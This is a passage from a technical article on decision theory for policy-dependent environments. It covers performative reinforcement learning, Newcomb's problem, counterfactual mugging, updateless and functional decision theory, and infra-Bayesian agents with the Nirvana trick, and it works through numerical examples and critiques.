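| Mandal | The policy drawn for the episode, not the mixture it came from | None for local stability, bounded transitions for global |
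| Alexander and colleagues | The agent's whole rule, including after impossible histories | Computable, with bounded total reward |

Mandal's assumption about mixtures leaves out the case in which the predictor knows only the mixture and not which policy the agent drew that day.

### Comparing whole policies

None of the algorithms for reaching stability would learn to one-box, because a stable mixture of policies for the Newcomb bandit must two-box almost always. Stability gives an alternative policy no credit for how the environment would respond to it. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), people who deploy a model usually want the optimal one, but a stable one is easier to find and certify, and the two coincide under certain conditions. Mandal and colleagues point out that finding the best policy to commit to is computationally intractable in the related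 setting of multi-step games against a responding opponent.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, seek the optimal policy directly. Their algorithm deploys two slightly different policies, measures what each earns in the environment it produces, and moves toward the one that earns more. In the Newcomb bandit, one-boxing with probability 0.4 earns 7 and one-boxing with probability 0.6 earns 8, so the algorithm would raise the probability of one-boxing. A Q-learner with either policy would lower that probability, because it compares the two actions within a single environment.

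The method provably finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time, but only under strong assumptions. The environment's response to the policy must be smooth, every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum frequency, and a bonus for randomness must be large relative to how strongly the environment reacts. The condition on visits excludes the transparent-box problem with a perfect predictor, where an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one. A larger bonus also lowers the reward at the optimum. In the Newcomb bandit, the optimum is to one-box with probability 0.993 when the bonus has a weight of 1, but with probability 0.62 when the weight is 10, which earns only 8.1.

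Bell and colleagues mention a similar approach, learning the expected reward as a function of the policy. They cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to policies converge to the best of the policies they consider, and Aryal and colleagues develop their infra-Bayesian agent along similar lines. The difficulty is the number of policies. With ten states and two actions, a Q-learner estimates 20 values, but there are 1,024 deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones. Testing a policy also takes longer than testing an action. For example, the car company would have to change its whole fleet and wait for other drivers to notice.

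## Choosing a whole policy in advance

Suppose the agent knows the environment ν_π that results from each policy π. It can then calculate each policy's expected total reward in that policy's own environment and follow the policy with the highest expected total. This policy is ex ante optimal, meaning that it is the best policy as judged before the agent has observed anything.

### One maximum instead of several

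For a lifetime of two steps, AIXI's planning formula is

max over a_1 of sum over e_1 of max over a_2 of sum over e_2 of (r_1 + r_2) × ξ(e_1, e_2 || a_1, a_2).

The value of the ex ante optimal policy is

max over π of sum over e_1 of sum over e_2 of (r_1 + r_2) × ν_π(e_1, e_2 || a_1, a_2),

where a_1 is the action π takes at the start and a_2 the action it takes after e_1. If ν_π is the same for every policy, the two formulas give the same result, as Hutter proved. If ν_π changes with π, a choice after one percept can alter the probability of the others, so the agent can no longer make each choice separately.

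In the rigged button machine, a first press of red pays if and only if the agent would press green after a blank. These are the policies that start with red:

| Press after a payment | Press after a blank | First payment | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 1 | 2 |
| Red | Green | 1 | 1.5 |
| Green | Red | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red | Red | 0 | 0.5 |

A step-by-step planner works out its second press before its first. In every ν_π, pressing red after a blank is rewarded half the time and pressing green never is. The planner therefore chooses red after a blank and earns 0.5, even if it knows the whole map from policies to environments.

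The best policy includes pressing green after a blank, which earns nothing, but the agent never has to do this because it never sees a blank. If the builder misreads the program 10% of the time, always pressing green earns an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while pressing red only after a blank earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. Always pressing green is still much better, but the agent now sees a blank one time in ten and has to press green knowing that it will earn nothing.

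### The price of the best policy

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands tails, and rewards the agent if the coin lands heads and the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, but half the time the coin lands tails and the agent loses $100 by following it. At that point the agent's goal hasn't changed, and it has learned only how the coin landed.

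Nesov (2009) rules out the easy ways around this in *Counterfactual Mugging*. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it can't sign a contract beforehand that would fine it $1,000 for refusing. The offer is made only once. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so practically no other copy of the agent collects the $10,000.

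Paying can be the best policy even when heads is very unlikely. If heads has probability q, paying is the better policy when q × 10,000 > (1 − q) × 100, or q > 1/101. With a 1% chance of heads, the policy of paying gains $1 on average, although the agent loses $100 in 99 cases out of 100.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

One commenter on Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. The predictor explains that it would have handed over $10,000 if its simulation of the agent had not refused to pay. The agent would then wish it were the sort that pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, it should want to be that sort of agent, which means paying when the coin lands tails.

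Wei Dai turned this attitude into a procedure five months later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes an agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. The world is a program that calls S, or several such programs if the agent is uncertain. The agent works out how these programs would run if S returned each possible output on input X, and chooses the output with the best expected result.

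Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that gives the agent $100 to start with. In one branch, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if S pays. In the other, it calls a predictor that examines S, and adds $10,000 if the predictor predicts that S would pay. With a perfect predictor, paying leaves $0 in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves $100 in both. The agent still counts the branch that it knows did not happen, which is why the theory was later named updateless decision theory (UDT).

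An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn containing five red and five white balls, and gives a probability for red before each draw. Its answer after a first red ball affects its score only in the orderings that begin with red, so its best answer is 4/9, the one Bayes' rule gives. Updateless choice differs from ordinary planning only if something outside the observed branch depends on the agent's response within it.

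Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, so an agent could fail to coordinate its choices. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent sees one side of a coin and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation shows it would have chosen differently after seeing the other side. If the agent thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that it would have chosen $10 after the other side, it expects to get more by choosing $10 now, and it may reason this way whichever side it sees. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, so it chooses $20 for both sides.

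McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of such a mapping f as

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible course of events, U(E) its utility, and M(f, E) its probability if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best f once, before any input arrives, and from then on only looks up its response. With f as the policy and M as the map from policies to environments, this is ex ante policy optimisation.

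Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from a single decision, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that an agent should treat as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent should then ask which output would lead to the best outcome. According to Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the theory relies on "subjunctive dependence", which can link a person's choice to a prediction of it without either causing the other. In Newcomb's problem, the same function determines both the agent's choice and the prediction, so the agent one-boxes. In the smoking case, the gene does not depend on the function's output, so the agent smokes.

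Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does better than causal decision theory (CDT) in Newcomb's problem, better than evidential decision theory (EDT) in the smoking case, and better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. In the hitchhiker problem, a driver who reads people well will rescue a traveller from the desert only if he expects her to pay him once they reach town. CDT and EDT agents would keep their money once they were safe, so the driver leaves them behind.

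UDT and FDT differ in how they treat "if the algorithm returned this output". According to LessWrong, Dai prefers something closer to evidential conditioning, while FDT changes a node in a causal-style graph. Both give up the standard game-theoretic requirement that a player's plan be optimal in every situation that could arise. LessWrong illustrates this with Alice, who threatens to beat up Bob if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $10 and carrying out the threat costs her another $50. If Bob always steals from forgiving people, the threat is worth making when he steals from vengeful people less than one time in six. Alice must then carry out the threat whenever he does steal, even though doing so at that point only costs her money.

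### Is it rational to pay?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the standard by which these theories judge a choice. As he reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he writes that the rational choice in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is to take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more. He denies that one-boxing is rational just because one-boxers usually end up richer. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he accepts that CDT can recommend a series of acts when the agent can identify another series that would have done better. He does not think this is very damaging, because an agent should try to do as well as it can in its present situation.

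A defender of policy choice can reply that the demand to avoid every certain loss also rules out some attractive bets. Suppose a good predictor offers a fair coin toss in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1, and nobody can enforce payment. If the agent wins, the predictor pays only if it expects that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that pays when it loses gains 50 cents on average, while one that never accepts a certain loss gains nothing. The example doesn't refute Schwarz's position, since it may be useful to be bound to pay but irrational to pay when not bound.

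*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* puts it in nearly those terms. It treats paying as cooperation with one's past self, which it considers separate from decision theory, and reaches the same recommendations. Barnett defends a causal theory of whole policies and concedes that it is counterintuitive for the theory not to condition on observations. The thesis argues that a theory needs this feature for predictions and simulations to count, and that the feature becomes a virtue when an agent has to give others reliable assurances.

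Another objection, from the discussion under Nesov's post, concerns which beliefs the agent should use. A second predictor, "No-mega", might pay $10,000 to agents that would refuse Nesov's predictor. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Nesov's predictor otherwise, paying is the better policy when 4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p, or p < 0.33. (The commenter who worked this out got 9/29, or 0.31, by counting the $100 as $1,000.) Supporters answer that an agent facing Nesov's predictor has no reason to think No-mega nearly as likely, but an updateless agent uses the probabilities it had before the meeting. If it gave No-mega a probability of 0.4, it refuses to pay even after learning that it is facing Nesov's predictor. An agent that updates can correct bad initial beliefs, but an updateless agent keeps acting on them.

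An agent might also care only about outcomes that are still possible, given what it knows. It would refuse to pay after tails without contradicting itself. Before the toss it would gladly have committed to paying, but in Nesov's story it never had the chance. The dispute is over whether a judgement from a position the agent was never in gives it a reason to act now, and the calculations can't settle that.

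### Copies inside the predictor

A causal agent can also one-box without choosing a policy, if it is unsure whether it is real or simulated. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running an exact simulation of the agent. The simulated agent has the same thoughts and sees the same boxes, so the agent cannot tell which one it is when it decides. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds a general theory on this idea, which earlier writers had proposed for Newcomb's problem.

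If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, which is worth $1,000,000. If it is real, the contents are already settled, and one-boxing costs $1,000. With a credence of one half in each, one-boxing is ahead by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

Any credence above 1/1,001 in being the simulation is enough. The agent never supposes that its action influences the past or anything else outside its causal reach. The argument does need the simulated agent to care about the money the real one will receive, which Cooper and colleagues ensure by defining utility on the final outcome.

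A less reliable predictor raises the question of how to assign the credences. If the predictor is right 75% of the time, the ex ante values are $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as flipping a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The agent therefore decides once on heads and twice on tails.

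This is the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which philosophers dispute what someone should believe about a coin toss that determines how often she wakes. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it between the two tails situations, so the agent has probability 1/4 of being a simulation. "Thirders" give the three situations equal weight, which makes that probability 1/3. Generalised Thirding extends the thirder rule to any problem by setting the credence in a situation to the expected number of times it occurs, divided by the expected number of decisions overall.

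With the usual payoffs both views favour one-boxing, but they disagree if the opaque box can hold only $2,500. One-boxing is then worth $1,875 ex ante and two-boxing $1,625. A thirder calculates that one-boxing is worth 1/3 × 2,500 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $167, more than two-boxing. A halfer calculates the difference as 1/4 × 2,500 − 3/4 × 1,000 = −$125 and takes both boxes.

Thirding gives the right answer because it weights situations in the same way as the ex ante value. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, its ex ante value rises by $250 as p goes from 0 to 1. This total is the sum of the effects of one-boxing in each situation, weighted by how often the situation occurs. Generalised Thirding divides the same sum by the expected number of decisions, here 1.5, which gives about $167. The causal comparison therefore always has the same sign as the slope of the ex ante value. Cooper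 and colleagues credit Piccione and Rubinstein with the general result that if the environment depends on the agent only through exact copies, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal agent with these beliefs. This means the agent does not want to depart from the policy while it expects to follow it.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent's response to tails only after the coin has landed heads. An agent that sees tails is then equally likely to be real or simulated, and paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. If the predictor runs the simulation whichever way the coin lands, paying is worth $3,300, because the agent has one-third credence that it is a simulation whose answer has no effect.

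### Predictors that do not run copies

Some things depend on the agent's policy without running an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues therefore describe the environment through "dependants", parts of the world whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy. A dependence function F gives each dependant's behaviour for each policy. For the 75% predictor, the probability of a full box is F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

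In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora decides twice and forgets the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she believes that Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Three simulations per decision reproduce this function if Theodora follows the majority of the simulated Dorotheas with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation is 6/7.

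With these beliefs, three policies are ratifiable. Dorothea can cooperate with probability 0.88, which is ex ante optimal and worth about 2.19; never cooperate, which is worth 2.08; or cooperate with probability 0.36, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy. (The paper's formula for these values omits a square, but its solutions are correct.) The method therefore permits a causal agent to choose the best policy, but it also permits the other two. The worst policy is ratifiable because the agent checks only whether a small shift toward some action would help, and a small shift has no first-order effect at either the worst or the best policy.

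How far the construction reaches depends on the shape of F:

| Construction | Condition on F | Result for the ex ante optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of simulations | A polynomial with non-negative coefficients | Ratifiable |
| Ever closer approximations by simulations | Continuous | Ratifiable policies of the approximations converge to it, or to the set of such policies if there are several |
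| Simulations chosen to match F near the current policy | Differentiable | Ratifiable |
| Generalised Generalised Thirding | Differentiable | Ratifiable |

Generalised Generalised Thirding does not require simulations. The agent gives each dependant a weight and a rule that translates the agent's action into the dependant's. For the 75% predictor, it could use a weight of 1 and suppose that one-boxing as the dependant fills the box with probability 0.75, and two-boxing with probability 0.25. The expected payoff of one-boxing is then higher by 0.5 × 500,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $249,500. With a weight of 1/2 and an exact translation, the agent has the thirder's credence of 1/3 that it is the dependant, and the difference is $332,667. Many choices of weights are legitimate, and they all make the same policies ratifiable. This flexibility makes it harder to read the credences as beliefs about where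 the agent is.

This all fails if F is discontinuous. Suppose the predictor fills the box exactly when p is at least 1/2. The best policy is then p = 1/2, worth $1,000,500. That policy is ratifiable only if the agent is indifferent between the actions, so its credences must make the possible effect on the opaque box worth exactly as much as the certain $1,000. If the transparent box held $2,000 instead, the best policy would be the same, but the credences would have to be different. Cooper and colleagues require that beliefs about one's location not depend on the payoffs, so no single set of beliefs can work in both cases. They prove a general theorem of this kind for beliefs that take exact copies seriously and give no credence to impossible situations.

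They also assume that the dependants randomise independently at each decision, and show that this assumption is necessary. The agent must also sometimes give credence to being someone whose observations differ from its own. For example, if the twins in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can tell which twin she is, and a causal agent who rules out being the other twin will defect.

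### Where the map comes from

Both approaches require knowing in advance how the environment depends on the policy. Dai assigns this to a "mathematical intuition" that estimates what would follow from each output, and says that how to handle uncertainty about mathematics is an open problem. This is hard because a deterministic algorithm has only one output for each input, so asking what would happen if it returned another means supposing something mathematically false. McAllister's M supplies the answers directly, and Cooper and colleagues include F among the given components in their definition of a decision problem.

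The choice of map can also determine which policy is best in the disputed cases. Cooper and colleagues condition on the policy, as evidential decision theory does. If the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, they count one-boxing as ex ante optimal, although an adult's commitment to it does not causally affect the forecast. A causal planner considering the same commitment would still take both boxes. The kitten problem has the same ambiguity, because the best policy there depends on whether ν_π lets the rate of infection vary with the policy.

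An agent that doesn't know the map from policies to environments could give a weight to each of several candidate maps and choose the policy with the highest weighted average value. Learning which candidate is true is harder, because a policy covers the agent's whole life, including its experiments. An agent that one-boxes on Monday to see what happens and two-boxes on Tuesday follows a single policy, and all its percepts come from the environment that the true map assigns to that policy. If the predictor forecasts each day's choice separately, the experiment still shows what each choice yields. If the predictor rewards only agents that would one-box on every day of their lives, the agent gets no reward on Monday because it will two-box on Tuesday, and it never observes what a consistent one-boxer receives.

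## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses that take the policy as input

An agent that weights candidate maps from policies to environments can learn the true map only if it is among the candidates. This requirement is hard to meet in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to weaken this requirement. Its hypotheses describe some properties of the environment and leave the rest unspecified, and they can also depend on the agent's policy.

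### Scoring a policy by its worst case

Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of bits and knows only that every second bit is 0. An ordinary Bayesian must also assign probabilities to the other bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all probability distributions under which every second bit is 0. This set is closed and convex, meaning it contains all limits and mixtures of its members. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the philosopher Isaac Levi named sets like this credal sets.

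The agent scores each policy by the lowest expected reward it could have under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest score. Aryal and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round, and the agent knows nothing about how they change. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls the second arm.

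An infra-Bayesian agent normally has several hypotheses, each with a weight, and averages their worst cases. Suppose it gives weight 1/2 to the hypothesis above and 1/2 to a hypothesis on which the arms give a reward with fixed probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. The first arm then scores 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.5 and the second scores 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the agent pulls the first.

To cover agents that act over several steps, Kosoy and Appel use a belief function Θ, which maps each policy π to a set Θ(π) of distributions over histories. For an ordinary environment, Θ(π) contains only the distribution that π produces in it, and for a policy-dependent environment, only the distribution that π produces in ν_π. Because the set has one member, the worst-case expected reward is the expected reward under that distribution, so the agent chooses the ex ante optimal policy. If the agent considers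 several policy-dependent environments possible without assigning them probabilities, it chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across them is highest.

### The Nirvana trick

A belief function can represent the dependence on the policy explicitly. Kosoy and Appel also found a way to represent it using only ordinary chronological environments. The agent fixes its policy before taking the minimum over environments, so the worst environment can differ from one policy to another.

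The infra-Bayesian construction defines, for each deterministic policy π', an environment that behaves as ν_π' does as long as the agent follows π'. If the agent deviates, it receives an unbeatable reward, called Nirvana, and the history ends. This environment is chronological because π' is a fixed part of its description and the reward depends only on the history and the current action. The hypothesis is the set of all these environments.

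In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, there are two such environments, one with a full box and one with an empty box:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, without the trick | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-boxing, without the trick | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxing, with the trick | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
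| Two-boxing, with the trick | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without the Nirvana trick, the worst case is that the opaque box is empty whatever the agent does, so the agent takes both boxes. With the trick, a wrong forecast gives the agent Nirvana, so the worst case is the environment with the correct forecast, and the agent takes only the opaque box. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the worst cases are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the values an evidential agent would calculate.

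The two theories differ in counterfactual mugging, where one environment is built from the policy of paying and the other from the policy of refusing. An agent that pays gets $4,950 on average in the first environment, and in the second it gets nothing on heads and Nirvana on tails. Its worst case is therefore $4,950, while the worst case for an agent that refuses is $0.

The agent must still be willing to pay after seeing tails. Ordinary conditioning would discard what could have happened on heads, leaving worst cases of −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps track of the discarded value. Each member of a set has a distribution, a scale λ and an offset b, and its score is λ times the expected reward plus b. When the agent sees tails, λ falls to 1/2 in both environments. The offset becomes 1/2 × $10,000 = $5,000 in the environment built from paying and stays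 at 0 in the other.

Paying then scores $5,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 in the first environment and Nirvana in the second. Refusing scores Nirvana in the first and $0 in the second. The agent pays, as it planned to. The full rule also rescales the scores, which does not change their order. Kosoy and Appel prove that such an agent never disagrees with its earlier plan in this way. The drawback is that its beliefs after an observation depend on what it values, because the offset is an amount of utility.

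### How large the reward must be

The unbeatable reward, Nirvana, is weighted by the probability that the agent receives it. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads 99% of the time, and the agent may leave before the toss with a certain $1,000. Staying with a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $100 = $9,899. But in the environment built from the policy of refusing, the agent gets nothing on heads, and it contradicts the forecast and reaches Nirvana only on tails. If Nirvana were worth $10,000, the largest payment in the game, the worst case for staying would be 0.01 × $10,000 = $100, and the agent would leave. Nirvana would have to be worth more than $100,000 for the agent to stay.

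Kosoy and Appel consider giving Nirvana infinite reward, which works whenever a wrong forecast has any chance of being exposed but makes the mathematics clumsier. They also consider having Nirvana give the maximum reward at every later step. This fits better with learning theory, but the theory then can't handle predictors that respond to what the agent would do in situations that are very unlikely or far in the future.

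When the reward is infinite, the trick also requires deterministic policies. An agent that randomises would deviate from every fixed π' with positive probability, so every environment would give it infinite expected reward. Kosoy and Appel treat the random device as part of the environment and using it as an action. In Death in Damascus, the agent can then stay, flee or toss a coin. If Death foresees the decision to toss the coin but not how it lands, tossing is worth 5 and the other two actions are worth 0.

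### When a wrong forecast stays hidden

The transparent box with a perfect predictor is harder, because an agent may never reach the situation in which the forecast is wrong. Write "one/two" for the policy of taking one box if the opaque box is full and two if it is empty, and name the other three policies in the same way. The predictor fills the box if the forecast policy takes one box on seeing a full box. The columns are the environments built from each policy:

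| Agent's policy | one/one | one/two | two/one | two/two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| one/two | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| two/one | Nirvana | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| two/two | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The policy one/two actually earns $1 million. But in the environment built from two/two, the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, as forecast, so it never shows that it would have taken one box if the box had been full. The worst case for one/two is therefore $1,000, the same as for always taking both boxes, and the agent has no reason to prefer the better policy.

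The tie disappears if the predictor has a small chance of error, such as a 1% chance of doing the opposite of its rule. In the environment built from two/two, the box is then full 1% of the time, and when it is full, an agent with the policy one/two takes one box and reaches Nirvana. If the reward in Nirvana is infinite, this environment is no longer the worst case for one/two. The policy one/two scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and two/two scores $11,000.

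If Nirvana were worth only $1,001,000, the largest payoff in the game, the two policies would still tie, at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Nirvana would have to be worth at least $98,902,000 for one/two to get its true value of $990,010. The required amount grows in inverse proportion to the error. If the error is zero, even an infinite reward fails, because the agent has no chance of receiving it.

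Perfect prediction is not always a problem. The first press on the rigged button machine pays if and only if the agent would press green after a blank. If the agent plans to press green after a blank, and an environment built from another policy gives it one, pressing green exposes the wrong forecast. The worst case for always pressing green after red is therefore its true value of 2. Kosoy and Appel observe that the trick works when the agent makes a bad situation worse to avoid it, as it does here. The trick fails when the agent must give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a wrong forecast then keeps the agent from reaching it.

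### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal belief functions

Kosoy and Appel use these differences to define three kinds of belief function.

A belief function Θ is causal if it comes from a set of ordinary environments. More precisely, for every distribution in Θ(π), some chronological environment must produce that distribution under π and a member of Θ(π') under every other policy π'. The opaque version of Newcomb's problem is causal for deterministic policies even without Nirvana, because a machine that fills the box after the choice gives each agent the same payoff as the predictor would. Counterfactual mugging is not causal, because the reward on heads would have to be $10,000 for a policy that pays on tails and $0 for one that refuses, after the same history.

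A belief function is pseudocausal if it contains no Nirvana and meets a condition weaker than causality: any distribution in Θ(π) that gives positive probability only to histories π' could also produce must belong to Θ(π') too. Counterfactual mugging satisfies this condition because each policy's distribution gives positive probability to a response to tails that the other policy would never make. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding Nirvana in the right places turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one, and that removing it recovers the original.

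An acausal belief function need not meet either condition. For the transparent box with a perfect predictor, Θ(two/two) contains the history in which the agent sees an empty box and takes both. An agent with the policy one/two could also produce this history, so pseudocausality would require adding it to Θ(one/two), which would lower that policy's score from $1,000,000 to $1,000. If the predictor has a 1% error rate, the distribution for two/two also includes the history in which the agent sees a full box and takes both. The policy one/two could not produce that history, so the belief function is pseudocausal.

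The rigged button machine does not strictly meet the condition either. An agent that always presses green after red gets two payments, and an agent that would press red after a blank could produce the same history. The condition therefore requires adding this history to the second agent's set. Its total reward is 2, above the 0.5 the agent already expects, so adding it does not change the worst case.

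One can handle an acausal problem by using the belief function directly, since Θ(one/two) contains only the history with the million. Kosoy and Appel also offer a way to keep the set of environments. They mark some departures as possible even though they have probability zero, and still count them as infinitely good. The policy one/two then avoids the bad environment, as it did with the 1% error.

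An infra-Bayesian agent given the correct belief function chooses the ex ante optimal policy in problems such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. In this limited sense, Kosoy was right to say on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", including these two. But Kosoy and Appel describe their treatment of these problems as a kind of cheating, because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis and does not show that the agent could learn it.

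### A program that takes one box

Aryal and colleagues describe their 2026 program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. A set of distributions can be infinite, but the program stores only its corner points, because only they can determine a worst case. At each step, the program calculates the worst case for each policy in a list of candidates and draws an action from the policy with the best worst case.

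They tested it on their small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. For an agent that one-boxes with probability p and a predictor of accuracy α, the expected reward can be written as

11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11).

This is a straight line in p, so the best policy is always to one-box if α is above 0.55 and always to two-box if it is below. One-boxing earns 10α and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2, while with a random predictor they earn 5 and 6. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy and earned the corresponding reward.

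We can conclude little about learning or worst-case scoring from this result. The program contains the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and the authors note that the agent has nothing left to learn. The predictor's rule gives exactly one forecast probability for each p, so the worst case is taken over a single possibility. An ordinary program that calculated the expected reward of each candidate policy would make the same choices. The authors do not mention the Nirvana trick, which the agent does not need because its beliefs take the policy as a direct input.

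Worst-case scoring would matter if the agent did not know the accuracy. Suppose it knows only that α lies between 0.5 and 1. If p is above 1/2, the worst accuracy is 0.5 and the agent expects 6 − p. If p is below 1/2, the worst accuracy is 1 and it expects 1 + 9p. Its worst-case expectation is highest at p = 1/2, where it expects 5.5 whatever the accuracy. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over that range would one-box and expect 7.5. The infra-Bayesian agent would flip a coin unless it could rule out accuracies below 0.55.

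Aryal and colleagues also report that the same approach found the optimal policies, some of which require randomising, in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version and a coordination game. They argue that the agent one-boxes for the correct reason, whereas an evidential agent does so without modelling the causal structure. Their Newcomb test cannot show this difference, because both agents take the same action.

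### What pessimism costs

Worst-case scoring did affect the results in another of their experiments. Two arms give a reward with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky.

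The experiment measures regret, the shortfall compared with a policy that knows the true world. These are the median totals for the Bayesian agent that always takes the action that looks best:

| True chance of a risky world | Bayesian's initial estimate | Bayesian's regret | Infra-Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

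The infra-Bayesian agent behaved like a Bayesian agent that was nearly certain of danger. This protected it when danger was common, but when danger was rare, its regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Each pull of the weaker arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls. The gain in the second row also depends on the Bayesian agent starting with a badly wrong estimate.

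Readers of Kosoy and Appel's work objected early on that the worst case can be very far from the average. For example, a person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but shouldn't plan the day around that. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and averages over hypotheses, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

Suppose a meteor may strike. If it doesn't, gambling is worth 0.7 and saying goodbye to family is worth 0.6. If it does, gambling is worth 0 and saying goodbye is worth 0.1. An agent with a single hypothesis that allows both possibilities compares the worst cases, which are 0 for gambling and 0.1 for saying goodbye, so it says goodbye. An agent that gives weight 0.95 to a hypothesis with no meteor and 0.05 to one where it strikes compares the weighted averages, which are 0.665 for gambling and 0.575 for saying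 goodbye, so it gambles. If saying goodbye were also worth 0 when the meteor strikes, the meteor hypothesis would give both actions the same score and would not affect this agent's choice.

This answers the objection only if someone correctly decides which possibilities get weights and which belong together in a set. The two agents above differ only in that decision. Everitt and colleagues left a similar problem open for causal decision theory, where the agent's choice can depend on which uncertainty the modeller puts in the hidden state. One reader asked what feature of reality determines the set. A credal set represents the hypothesis that the true distribution is somewhere inside it. This gives the set a meaning but doesn't determine which set to use, because an agent can still choose between a large set that surely contains the true distribution and a small one that is more useful.

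Another objection is that the decision theory results don't depend on worst-case scoring. If a wrong forecast counts as infinitely bad and the agent scores each policy by its best case, one-boxing still scores $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Kosoy accepts this, but argues that only the worst case gives a guarantee. If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis, the agent can count on at least that hypothesis's worst-case value.

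Critics also see the Nirvana trick as circular, because it adds outcomes with infinite value so that the minimum will ignore them, and one could just as well remove the wrong forecasts by hand. But in a later reformulation of the theory, the reward follows from the definition of a worst case. A hypothesis in that version describes complete histories, and choosing an action removes the histories that contradict that action. If none remain, the agent takes the minimum over an empty set, which is by convention the largest possible value (infinity if utilities have no upper limit, 1 if they lie between 0 and 1). This makes the trick less arbitrary, though the modeller must still supply the rule that links forecasts to policies.

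### Learning the hypothesis

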